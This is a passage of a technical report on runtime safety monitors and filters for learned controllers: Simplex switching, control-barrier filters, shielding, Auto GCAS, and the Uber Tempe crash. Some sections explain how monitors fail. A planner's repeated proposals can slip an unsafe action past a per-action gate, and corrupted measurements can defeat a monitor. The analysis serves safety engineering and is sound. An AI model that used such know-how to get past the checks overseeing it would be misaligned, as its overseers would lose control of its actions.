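According to Popov and Strigini, a change to the main program is guaranteed to help only if it corrects some failures and creates no new ones. A programmer who fixes a single line can sometimes argue that the fix meets this condition. It is much harder to argue that a retrained network meets it, because the same weights affect the network's response to many inputs.

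Engineers often estimate a checker's coverage by *fault injection*, deliberately adding errors and counting how many it catches. Popov and Strigini accept this for computer faults caused by cosmic rays, since stronger radiation in a laboratory can produce the same mix of faults more quickly. They see no such reason to trust it for design errors, because the injected errors may not resemble real ones. The same objection applies to a monitor tested on artificial driving mistakes.

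### From lost coverage to inversion

The monitor reduced crashes for every controller at every traffic level, so the experiment does not show an inversion. This result was almost guaranteed, because the set-up ruled out induced harm. In the notation of the first section, $b$ is zero and $D(c)$ is $-a$. Doubling the number of vehicles reduced the benefit from about 0.52 prevented crashes per kilometre to 0.31.

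Terrosi and colleagues describe two ways a real monitor could do harm. It could brake hard on a false alarm and cause a rear-end collision, which they say happens frequently in road tests of some automated vehicles. It could also interrupt a bold manoeuvre that the driver would have completed safely. For example, a network might learn to merge into small gaps, and the monitor might then brake halfway through. In that case retraining would raise $b$ even though the network's own driving had become no more dangerous.

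Their data suggest that false alarms would matter if the monitor could brake at any time. With C5 and twice as many vehicles, it raised a false alarm in 0.8 percent of time steps, twice the rate for C1. At ten steps per second, that is about five steps a minute. There were probably fewer separate alarms, because one alarm can last several steps. Some may also have been justified, since any alert more than two seconds before a crash counted as false. But even one needless emergency stop every few minutes would give following drivers many chances to hit the car.

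The monitor increases overall risk when the rate of crashes it causes, $b$, exceeds the rate it prevents, $a$, and training a better driver makes $a$ smaller. C5 still drove so badly that the monitor would have had to cause about 0.31 crashes per kilometre to cancel its benefit. If a mature driver had only one preventable crash per million kilometres, a monitor that caused two over the same distance would increase risk. Similarly, when air traffic control improves, TCAS has fewer collisions to prevent, so it would take fewer TCAS-caused collisions to outweigh its benefit.

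### How far the numbers can be trusted

Terrosi and colleagues warn that the simulated car was immature. Even C5 without the monitor crashed every 2 to 3.5 kilometres. That gave them plenty of crashes to count, but they don't expect their figures to apply to real vehicles. They say the experiment proves that the effect can occur but doesn't show how common it is.

The published results include no confidence intervals. Each controller drove 600 scenarios at each traffic level, so it had at most 600 crashes there. With twice as many vehicles, at most 150 of C2's crashes and 240 of C5's would have remained with the monitor on. Using those maximum counts, a rough 95 percent interval for the change in the car's crash rate runs from a 4 percent fall to a 45 percent rise. The drop in coverage is much larger than its sampling error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rise in the crash rate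 is less certain at any one traffic level. It appears at all four levels, but the 4 percent rise in the lightest traffic could come from rounding in the published figures.

All five controllers also came from one course of training, and another might have produced different results. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2021), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the work, reports coverage of 75 percent for C1, 82 percent for C2 and 74 percent for C5. Coverage declined much less there than in the 2022 results.

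No direct replication appears to have been published by October 2026. The nearest recent work, on robot arms, is *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested one monitor design on four learned policies that carry out spoken-style instructions in a simulated kitchen. The monitor compares the objects a policy visually attends to with those in a successful run, and stops the robot if they differ for long enough. It stopped 87 to 100 percent of failed attempts, depending on the policy, and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 percent of successful ones.

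These results show that one design can work with several learned controllers, but Darwish and colleagues recalibrated it for each policy. The thresholds ranged from 1.79 to 2.83 times the normal variation, so a threshold that suited one policy could be badly wrong for another. Darwish and colleagues also did not test whether an unchanged monitor loses coverage as its controller learns, because they compared different policies rather than successive versions of one.

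### Reassessment after each retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to reassess the driver and monitor together every time they change the learned part. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) similarly says that after an update to the software or decision model, earlier real or simulated miles may no longer indicate how safe the vehicle is.

The obvious objection is cost, since a company that updates its network every month cannot drive millions of kilometres each time. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change*, worked out how much of the old evidence can carry over. Suppose engineers have confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Even after unlimited failure-free experience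 with the old version, the most pessimistic belief consistent with their assumptions leaves two possibilities. The new version fails with some very low probability $\varepsilon$ per trip, or it fails with probability $p$, the highest that would be acceptable. After $n$ failure-free trips with the new version, their confidence that it is safe enough is at least

$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^n}.$$

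On the first day, when $n$ is zero, this equals $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is 90 percent, $p$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, reaching 95 percent takes about 750,000 failure-free trips. Earlier experience is therefore valuable only as far as engineers can justify $\varphi$ for the complete vehicle.

Adding a monitor that can only prevent failures is easier to justify, because the new system fails only in situations where the old one failed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues observe that design errors that make an extra safety channel harmful are quite rare. Retraining the driver under an existing monitor offers no such guarantee, and the comparison of C2 with C5 shows that a better driver is not enough to justify a high $\varphi$. Paired runs of the complete car can provide some of the missing evidence if the monitor can brake whenever it would on the road, so that the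 runs include the crashes it causes.

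## Filters and backup controllers that override a learned policy

The monitor in the previous section prevented only some crashes, and the number depended on the driver. Control engineers also have stricter designs that aim to keep a system safe whatever its learned controller does. These designs are forms of *runtime assurance*, which means checking a controller's actions during operation and correcting them or switching to a backup. Their safety proofs assume an accurate model of the physics, working sensors and a safe backup. If any of these assumptions is false, the mechanism can replace a safe action with a dangerous one.

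### Switching while recovery is still possible

The *Simplex* design has a learned controller that nobody has verified, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in control. Many times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the action that the learned controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state the system would be in at the next check.
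3. It works out whether the backup could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, the learned controller acts. If not, the backup takes over.

The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a popular version of the design skips step 3. This version simulates the learned controller a short way ahead and switches to the backup only if the predicted path reaches an unsafe state, which can be too late because of inertia and delays.

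For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. A monitor that looks one second ahead predicts no collision until the obstacle is 20 m away. The backup then brakes fully, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A monitor that uses the recoverable set and checks every tenth of a second would switch to the backup 25 to 27 m from the obstacle, and the car would stop in time.

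Miller and colleagues also show that switching at the edge of the recoverable set can be overcautious, because the learned controller might have turned back on its own. They instead used reinforcement learning to train a switching rule, which left the untrusted controller in charge more of the time in most of their simulated scenarios.

### The smallest change that keeps the system safe

A *control-barrier filter* adjusts the learned controller's action instead of switching to a different controller. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. If the state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

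$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. When $h$ is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it has to level off. If the inequality always holds, $h(t)$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a system that starts safe stays safe. Given the learned controller's proposal $u_L$, the filter solves

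$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u-u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above},$$

where $U$ is the set of actions that the brakes, motors or other actuators can deliver.

For the car, let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $b$ the hardest braking available. A natural choice is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, the inequality becomes

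$$u \le -b + \frac{b\gamma h}{v}.$$

At 20 m/s, with the obstacle 40 m away and $b$ equal to 8 m/s², $h$ is 15 m. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, the limit on $u$ is −8 + 6, or −2 m/s². The filter therefore brakes at 2 m/s² if the learned controller commands a constant speed, and changes nothing if the controller is already braking at 3 m/s².

*Shielding* applies a similar idea to systems with finitely many states and actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains how a program computes the shield by solving a game against the environment. The shield allows an action only if the controller can still avoid a violation forever afterwards, whatever the environment does within the model. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice. When chance makes it impossible to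 guarantee safety, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose probability of staying safe is too low. All of these shields need a model that includes every safety-relevant aspect of the environment.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls up a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. It is close to the Simplex design, except that engineers wrote its rules by hand and a human pilot takes the place of the learned controller.

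Skoog's 2009 NASA slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describe how it works. The software continually predicts the path of a recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a straight climb. It compares that path with the highest point in each band of distance on a stored terrain map. When the recovery would soon come too close to the ground, the autopilot takes over and flies it. This is the check in step 3 above of whether the backup would still work.

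Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, "do no harm" means that the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. For Skoog, it means that the system should act only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". The software checks its own data before it acts. Preventing collisions comes last partly because pilots often ignore or switch off systems that interrupt them needlessly.

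The test team simulated every run before flying it. Pilots then dived at terrain, at first leaving at least four seconds to recover by hand if the system did nothing. For some runs the team reduced this margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by autumn 2010. If those recoveries were representative, the failure rate is probably below 0.2 percent.

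That result mostly concerns the third requirement, preventing collisions. Testing "do no harm" means flying where the system should stay inactive. The last test flight went low through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to look for unwarranted pull-ups, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The tests totaled 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A harmful activation that occurred on average once in 1,000 hours would have had an 87 percent chance of never appearing in 141 hours.

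Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012) reports that US Air Force pilots flew F-16s into the ground in 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people in total. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, entered service in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports a more recent manufacturer's count of at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Navy will also install it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

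These counts cover the crashes that Auto GCAS prevented, but not any that it caused. The Air Force investigates the loss of a fighter, so a crash caused by Auto GCAS would be hard to overlook, and the system has very probably made flying safer overall. Even so, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that after the system entered service, the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

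### Limits on harm in small civilian aircraft

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the FAA, propose a way to certify a similar system for small civilian aircraft. They borrow from the rules for TCAS and set separate limits for two kinds of failure. The probability of failing to clear terrain should be at most one in 1,000 per flight hour. The probability of a false activation that creates a risk of collision should be lower, at most one in 10,000 per flight hour near airports and one in 100,000 per flight hour in cruise.

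Even the strictest of these limits is fairly permissive. American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, and only some of those involved flying into terrain. A system at the cruise limit would create dangerous situations about as often as small aircraft had fatal accidents of all kinds. It could still save lives if pilots usually noticed false activations and disconnected the system. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to do this well in clear daylight. In cloud, the pilot would first have to check other instruments to tell whether the activation was false.

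Their experimental system flew 53 times for a total of 61 hours, and the flights exposed critical deficiencies in its software. They conclude that flight tests and simulator sessions alone cannot measure such low failure rates, and that developers will also need Monte Carlo simulation.

### A braking rule that causes a crash on ice

A filter can be right in some conditions and wrong in others. In an idealised example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s when an obstacle appears 40 m ahead. The learned policy proposes moving 2 m sideways into an empty lane, but the filter assumes a dry road and applies full braking instead.

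| | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 25 m | 100 m |
| Result of full braking | Stops 15 m short | Hits at about 15.5 m/s |
| Distance needed to move 2 m sideways | 14 m | 28 m |

On ice, the sideways move would have worked, but full braking uses up the grip that the tyres need for steering. The control-barrier filter described above requires at least 2 m/s² of braking from the start, which is all the ice can provide, so the car would hit the obstacle at the same speed as under full braking.

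The inversion covers more than ice. Braking fails if the grip is below $v^2/2d$, which is 5 m/s² here. Moving a distance $w$ sideways works if the grip is at least $2wv^2/d^2$, or 1 m/s². Whenever the grip is between 1 and 5 m/s² and the policy would have steered correctly, the filter causes the crash. (If the car also has to stop drifting sideways before it reaches the obstacle, the manoeuvre on ice takes the full 40 m, so there is no room for error.)

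The filter's value depends on how often the learned policy fails. Suppose the policy doesn't react to the obstacle in 10 percent of these encounters, on either surface. On a dry road the filter prevents all of those crashes, so $D(c)$ is −0.10. On ice the car crashes in every encounter with the filter on and in 10 percent with it off, so $D(c)$ is +0.90. If a share $p$ of the encounters happen on ice, the overall change in risk is $p - 0.10$, so the filter reduces crashes overall if fewer than 10 percent of encounters are on ice. A test programme in a warm climate would never reveal the inversion.

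### Other routes to inversion

A filter can also cause a crash when its model is correct but no allowed action exists. Suppose the obstacle appears only 20 m ahead on a dry road. The barrier inequality now requires 10 m/s² of braking, but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s². The optimisation has no solution, so engineers have to decide in advance what the software does next. If it brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, although steering around it would have taken only 14 m of road.

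Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, address this problem with an ordered list of fallbacks. The robot first tries a safe stop, then backs up to its last good state, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a human for help. They assume that a safe stop is always available within the robot's normal operating conditions, but this assumption can fail, as it does for the car 20 m from the obstacle.

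*Deadlock* occurs when the filter keeps the system safe by its own definition but leaves it stuck. For example, if a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the filter may make the smallest change that prevents a collision, which is to slow the robot down. The robot then stops in front of the pillar, even though it could have passed by stepping to either side. Getting stuck wastes time in a warehouse and could be fatal on a railway crossing. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside how often it collides.

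*Repeated switching* can occur when the backup brings the system just inside the recoverable set and the monitor immediately returns control to the learned controller. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, alternating between them may take the vehicle straight toward the obstacle. Engineers can require a larger safety margin before the monitor returns control, or not return control at all.

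A one-way switch can also be dangerous, because *the backup may be unsafe in the current state*. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a switch for a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute. The training penalty was 1 for leaving the permitted flight area and $\alpha$ for using the parachute. A larger $\alpha$ makes the switch less likely to end a flight. The parachute penalty is the same whether the drone is above an empty field or a busy road, so the switch does not learn to avoid bringing the drone down on traffic. An engineer could fix this by making $\alpha$ depend on what is below the drone.

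Finally, the filter may *share a sensor error with the controller*. If the error makes an obstacle appear farther away than it is to both of them, the filter lets a dangerous action through. This is usually unresolved harm. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Auto GCAS, which takes data from the jet's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

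Sensor errors can cause harm by triggering the filter. LeClair and colleagues describe how ice in an airspeed sensor could make a stall-protection system push an aircraft's nose down when the aircraft isn't stalling. They argue for testing whether a safety system causes crashes as well as whether it prevents them, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

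### Experiments with and without a filter

Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated trials of robot arms doing long household tasks. A learned policy and other planners proposed several movements, a learned model ranked them by predicted progress and risk, and a hand-written shield removed any that broke fixed limits. Removing the learned ranking lowered the task completion rate by 7 percentage points. Removing the shield lowered it by 3 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

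Of the two comparisons, the one with ranking alone is closer to switching the shield off, but it doesn't settle whether the shield helped. It also measures completed tasks rather than harm. Zhong and colleagues report that the share of collisions their model failed to predict fell from 21 to 14 percent. But they also say they compared the systems at equal recall, which is hard to reconcile with that drop because recall is the share of collisions predicted.

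Filters did better in older experiments, but the settings were simpler. Könighofer and colleagues describe researchers who wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games and used them to shield learned players. The shielded players were the safest Atari players at the time. Lazarus and colleagues found that their trained parachute switch consistently outperformed one that engineers had designed by hand. They limited the switch to a simple weighted sum of features such as speed, wind and distance to the boundary so that people could inspect it.

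None of these headline results separates the harm a filter prevented from the harm it caused. A simulator that uses the same physics as the filter also cannot reveal an inversion like the one on ice. To find it, an engineer would need paired runs that vary the simulator's grip while keeping the filter's assumed grip at 8 m/s².

### When assurance does not depend on the controller

If the gate between a learned controller and the actuators guarantees safety by itself, engineers can retrain the controller without redoing the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) works out what a gate would need to provide that guarantee.

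A common design uses a gate that tests each proposed action separately. This can fail when the planner responds to a rejection by proposing something else, as many learned planners do. Suppose the gate wrongly approves an unsafe action 5 percent of the time. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the gate approves at least one of ten proposals with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. With 50 proposals, the probability is about 92 percent. Repeated proposals are enough to cause this failure, even if nothing in the controller is designed to evade the gate.

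In Wan and colleagues' alternative, safety does not depend on how the controller chooses, provided that three conditions hold:

- The gate calculates a whole set of allowed actions without relying on the controller's proposals, and there is a known limit on the probability that the set contains *any* unsafe action.
- The controller has no other way to reach the actuators.
- If the proposal is outside the set, a fallback takes over, and engineers have certified that the fallback is safe from every state the gate can lead to.

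The probability of a safety violation during a run is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ covers errors in estimating the system's state, $\varepsilon_t$ covers errors in calculating the allowed set at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the certified analysis of the system and fallback is wrong. At ten decisions a second, an error probability of one in a million per decision adds up to 3.6 percent in an hour. Wan and colleagues recommend calculating the allowed set without random sampling, which makes every $\varepsilon_t$ zero and leaves state estimation as the only source of statistical error.

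The condition on the set is provably both necessary and sufficient for limiting unsafe proposals under every possible controller. The proof does not show that the condition is necessary for safety, because an action that lacks a certificate may still be harmless. Simplex and control-barrier filters are special cases of this result.

Such a limit also restricts inversion, because $D(c)$ cannot exceed the probability of harm with the mechanism on. But a limit that holds on average may fail in some regimes. If one trip in 1,000 is icy and the certified analysis assumes a dry road, $\eta$ could be as low as 0.001 even though the fallback fails on every icy trip.

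Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any gate can do with imperfect sensors. Suppose the learned policy proposes to start braking 30 m from an obstacle, which is safe on a dry road and disastrous on ice. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the probability that the gate approves this plan on ice, $\beta$ the probability that it refuses the plan on a dry road, and $\delta$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two surfaces look to the sensors. Then

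$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If the surfaces look identical to the sensor, $\delta$ is zero, and a gate that approves the plan on ice at most 1 percent of the time must refuse it on dry roads at least 99 percent of the time. A better sensor can change this by distinguishing the surfaces, but more computing power or a better learned policy cannot.

### Corrupted measurements

Engineers can estimate the error rate of ordinary sensor noise and include it in $\Gamma$, but they can't do this for deliberate corruption. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, preprint, October 2026) studies learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where many of the measurements come from phones that the operator doesn't control. The usual guarantees for a Simplex monitor assume that the monitor has the correct state of the system, or that its errors follow a known random pattern.

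Al-Eryani proves that, when there is no other measurement noise, the guarantee holds under attack only if the measurements are redundant enough to determine whether the system is near its safety limit. The monitor doesn't have to reconstruct the entire state, which makes the condition easier to meet. Without that redundancy, a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce identical measurements, so any monitor that relies on them must either interrupt safe operation or miss some dangerous situations.

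In Al-Eryani's example network, using three trusted measurements, which phones cannot influence, raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Al-Eryani's paper and the one by Wan and colleagues are both recent preprints. Their central results are mathematical, so other researchers can check them without repeating an experiment, but neither paper shows how often real systems meet the conditions for those results.

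### How filter designers reply

Designers of filters know about most of these problems, and one standard answer is to use *robust margins*, designing for the worst plausible conditions. If the filter is always set for 2 m/s² of grip, it will never order a stop that the ice cannot provide. But a car with only 40 m of visibility would then be limited to about 12.6 m/s even on a dry road, where 25 m/s would be safe. A smaller margin would allow higher speeds but would not cover some icy roads.

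Designers can also *guarantee feasibility* by choosing $h$ so that an allowed action exists in every state where $h$ is at least zero. The car's filter already has this property on a dry road, because full braking satisfies the inequality whenever $h$ is at least zero. When the obstacle appeared at 20 m, $h$ suddenly became negative, so the guarantee no longer applied. Limiting the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance it can see would prevent this, unless something moves into its path.

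Another option is to give the backup more than one escape path. LeClair and colleagues report that early tests with several escape paths suggest small aircraft may avoid terrain with gentler manoeuvres than engineers had expected. A car's backup could likewise choose between braking and steering, but it would then have to detect whether the next lane was empty. The extra perception would make the backup more complex, and simplicity is much of the reason to trust a backup.

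*Independent sensing* addresses shared errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, warns that parts of a system that share data and internal representations can fail together. A separate grip sensor would give the car independent information, which a second program reading the same camera would not. The sensor would also increase $\delta$ in Wan and colleagues' inequality, so the filter could be safer on ice and less restrictive on dry roads.

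A filter can also check its own model at runtime. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer in which the monitor restricts the learned controller only while the environment behaves as the safety proof assumes. On ice, the monitor would detect within a fraction of a second that the car was slowing at 2 m/s² instead of 8. If detection took 0.2 seconds, about 36 m would remain, enough for the 28 m sideways move. But the learned policy would then be driving without a filter, in conditions that are probably rare in its training data too.

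## The Uber crash in Tempe and the suppression of false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. When its software finally recognised the danger, it delayed braking for a second, because its designers wanted to avoid emergency stops for hazards that weren't there. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives enough detail to estimate how much each measure mattered.

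The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms. The software that classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other" was very probably trained on data, as was usual in self-driving cars by then. The rules for when and how hard to brake appear to have been hand-written, as do both safety measures, but the braking delay existed to compensate for mistakes in perception.

### From detection to impact

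The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
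| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

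At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the braking delay began. The delay ended at 0.2 seconds, when the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

No sensor reported a fault. A woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road is hard to classify, and some switching between labels is to be expected. The switching was much more harmful because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A program needs at least two positions to tell that something is crossing a road, and each change of label left only one. Herzberg was moving towards the car's lane throughout, but the software kept going back to treating her as an object that was standing still or travelling alongside.

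The system also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If it had consistently classified the victim as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path correctly, but only from her observed movement. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block.

### The one-second delay

Uber called the delay "action suppression". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the investigation, sets out the rules:

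1. A situation is an emergency if preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that builds up faster than 5 m/s³.
2. In an emergency, the software suppresses braking for one second while it checks the hazard and looks for another path. The operator can take over during this time, but gets no alert.
3. If the danger remains and braking within those limits would now prevent the collision, the car brakes.
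4. If not, the car sounds an alert and slows gradually. It does not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

In ordinary driving, this was a reasonable way to handle an immature perception system. Most false alarms disappear when the software rechecks the sensor data, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Uber expected a trained operator to deal with real emergencies.

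Together, these rules meant that the car would hardly brake at all for the most urgent real hazards. At 45 mph, a car that brakes within Uber's limits needs about 42 m to stop. Police tests at the site showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of about 9 m/s², enough to stop in roughly 22 m. If the software first recognised a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead, it would declare an emergency even though the brakes could stop the car in time. After the one-second delay, the car would be 20 m closer, and the collision would be even harder to prevent within the limits. Unless the obstacle moved or the car could steer around it, the delay would always end in the gradual slowdown.

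In Tempe, the recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. A rough calculation shows what different braking could have done from that point:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, with no delay | 31 to 35 mph |
| Same maximum, but building up at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Full braking at once | Stops at about the point of impact |

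Removing only the delay would have changed little, because the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The second row also requires Uber to drop its rule against braking just to reduce the impact. Even then, the car would probably have hit her because its braking built up slowly. In the first section's terms, the delay by itself probably left harm unresolved. Together with the other limits, it made the collision more severe and possibly turned a near miss into a death.

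### Volvo's emergency braking

A standard Volvo XC90 can warn its driver of a pedestrian or cyclist ahead and brake automatically. Uber disabled both functions whenever its own system was driving. According to an early NTSB account reported by Fortune (2018), Uber did this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two more specific reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

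These were sound reasons not to run the two systems together as they were. A car could become unpredictable if two controllers can each command the brakes and there is no rule for settling conflicts. In Tempe, however, Volvo's system would probably have done better than the one that replaced it.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking active. Its engineers knew the car's position and speed but had to estimate Herzberg's movement from video, so they tried 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle, assuming she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver didn't respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The car usually didn't have to stop, because slowing down gave her enough time to walk clear.

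The result is persuasive but probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce speed by at most 30 mph before hitting a cyclist, or 28 mph before hitting a pedestrian. A car travelling at about 44 mph would then still hit at 14 mph or more, which is hard to reconcile with the simulated figure. The 20 variations cover uncertainty about one event, so 17 out of 20 is not a success rate for pedestrian crashes in general.

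Independent tests support the same conclusion, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Compared with leaving Volvo's braking on, switching it off probably caused this death. That doesn't show the decision was an inversion across all of Uber's driving, because nobody measured how many crashes the radar interference and conflicting commands would have caused. But Uber could also have addressed those problems and kept the braking on. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during automated driving.

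### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

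The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two people in each car to one.

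The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which the NTSB thought methamphetamine might have influenced.

These causes are compatible with the explanation based on braking rules. The delay transferred the most urgent decisions to the operator, so its safety depended on whether she was watching. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. A driving system that fails less often can therefore make its human backup less reliable, much as the better-trained driver in the CARLA experiment got less protection from its monitor.

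### STPA and the missing question

Every part of the car's braking logic worked as Uber had designed it, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts would have missed the problem. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) also covers accidents in which every component works as specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide STPA into four steps in the *STPA Handbook* and say it has found more hazards than older methods, a claim examined later in the report.

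**Define the purpose.** Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury. They then list *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. For Uber's car, one hazard is failing to keep a safe distance from people and objects. Another is slowing so abruptly that the vehicle behind cannot avoid hitting it. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people".

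**Model the control structure.** The next step is a diagram of who or what controls the car, with commands going down and information coming back up. Here there are three possible controllers of the brakes:

- the operator, who watches the road and receives alerts;
- Uber's driving system, which uses its own sensors;
- Volvo's emergency braking, which uses Volvo's sensors.

Each controller acts on a *process model*, its current picture of the situation. In Tempe, the driving system's process model contained a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw immediately, such as controllers sending conflicting commands to one component. Uber and Volvo had found that flaw, and their solution removed one controller. The diagram would then prompt analysts to ask which of the others had taken over its responsibilities. It would also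 show that the operator received no information when the delay began.

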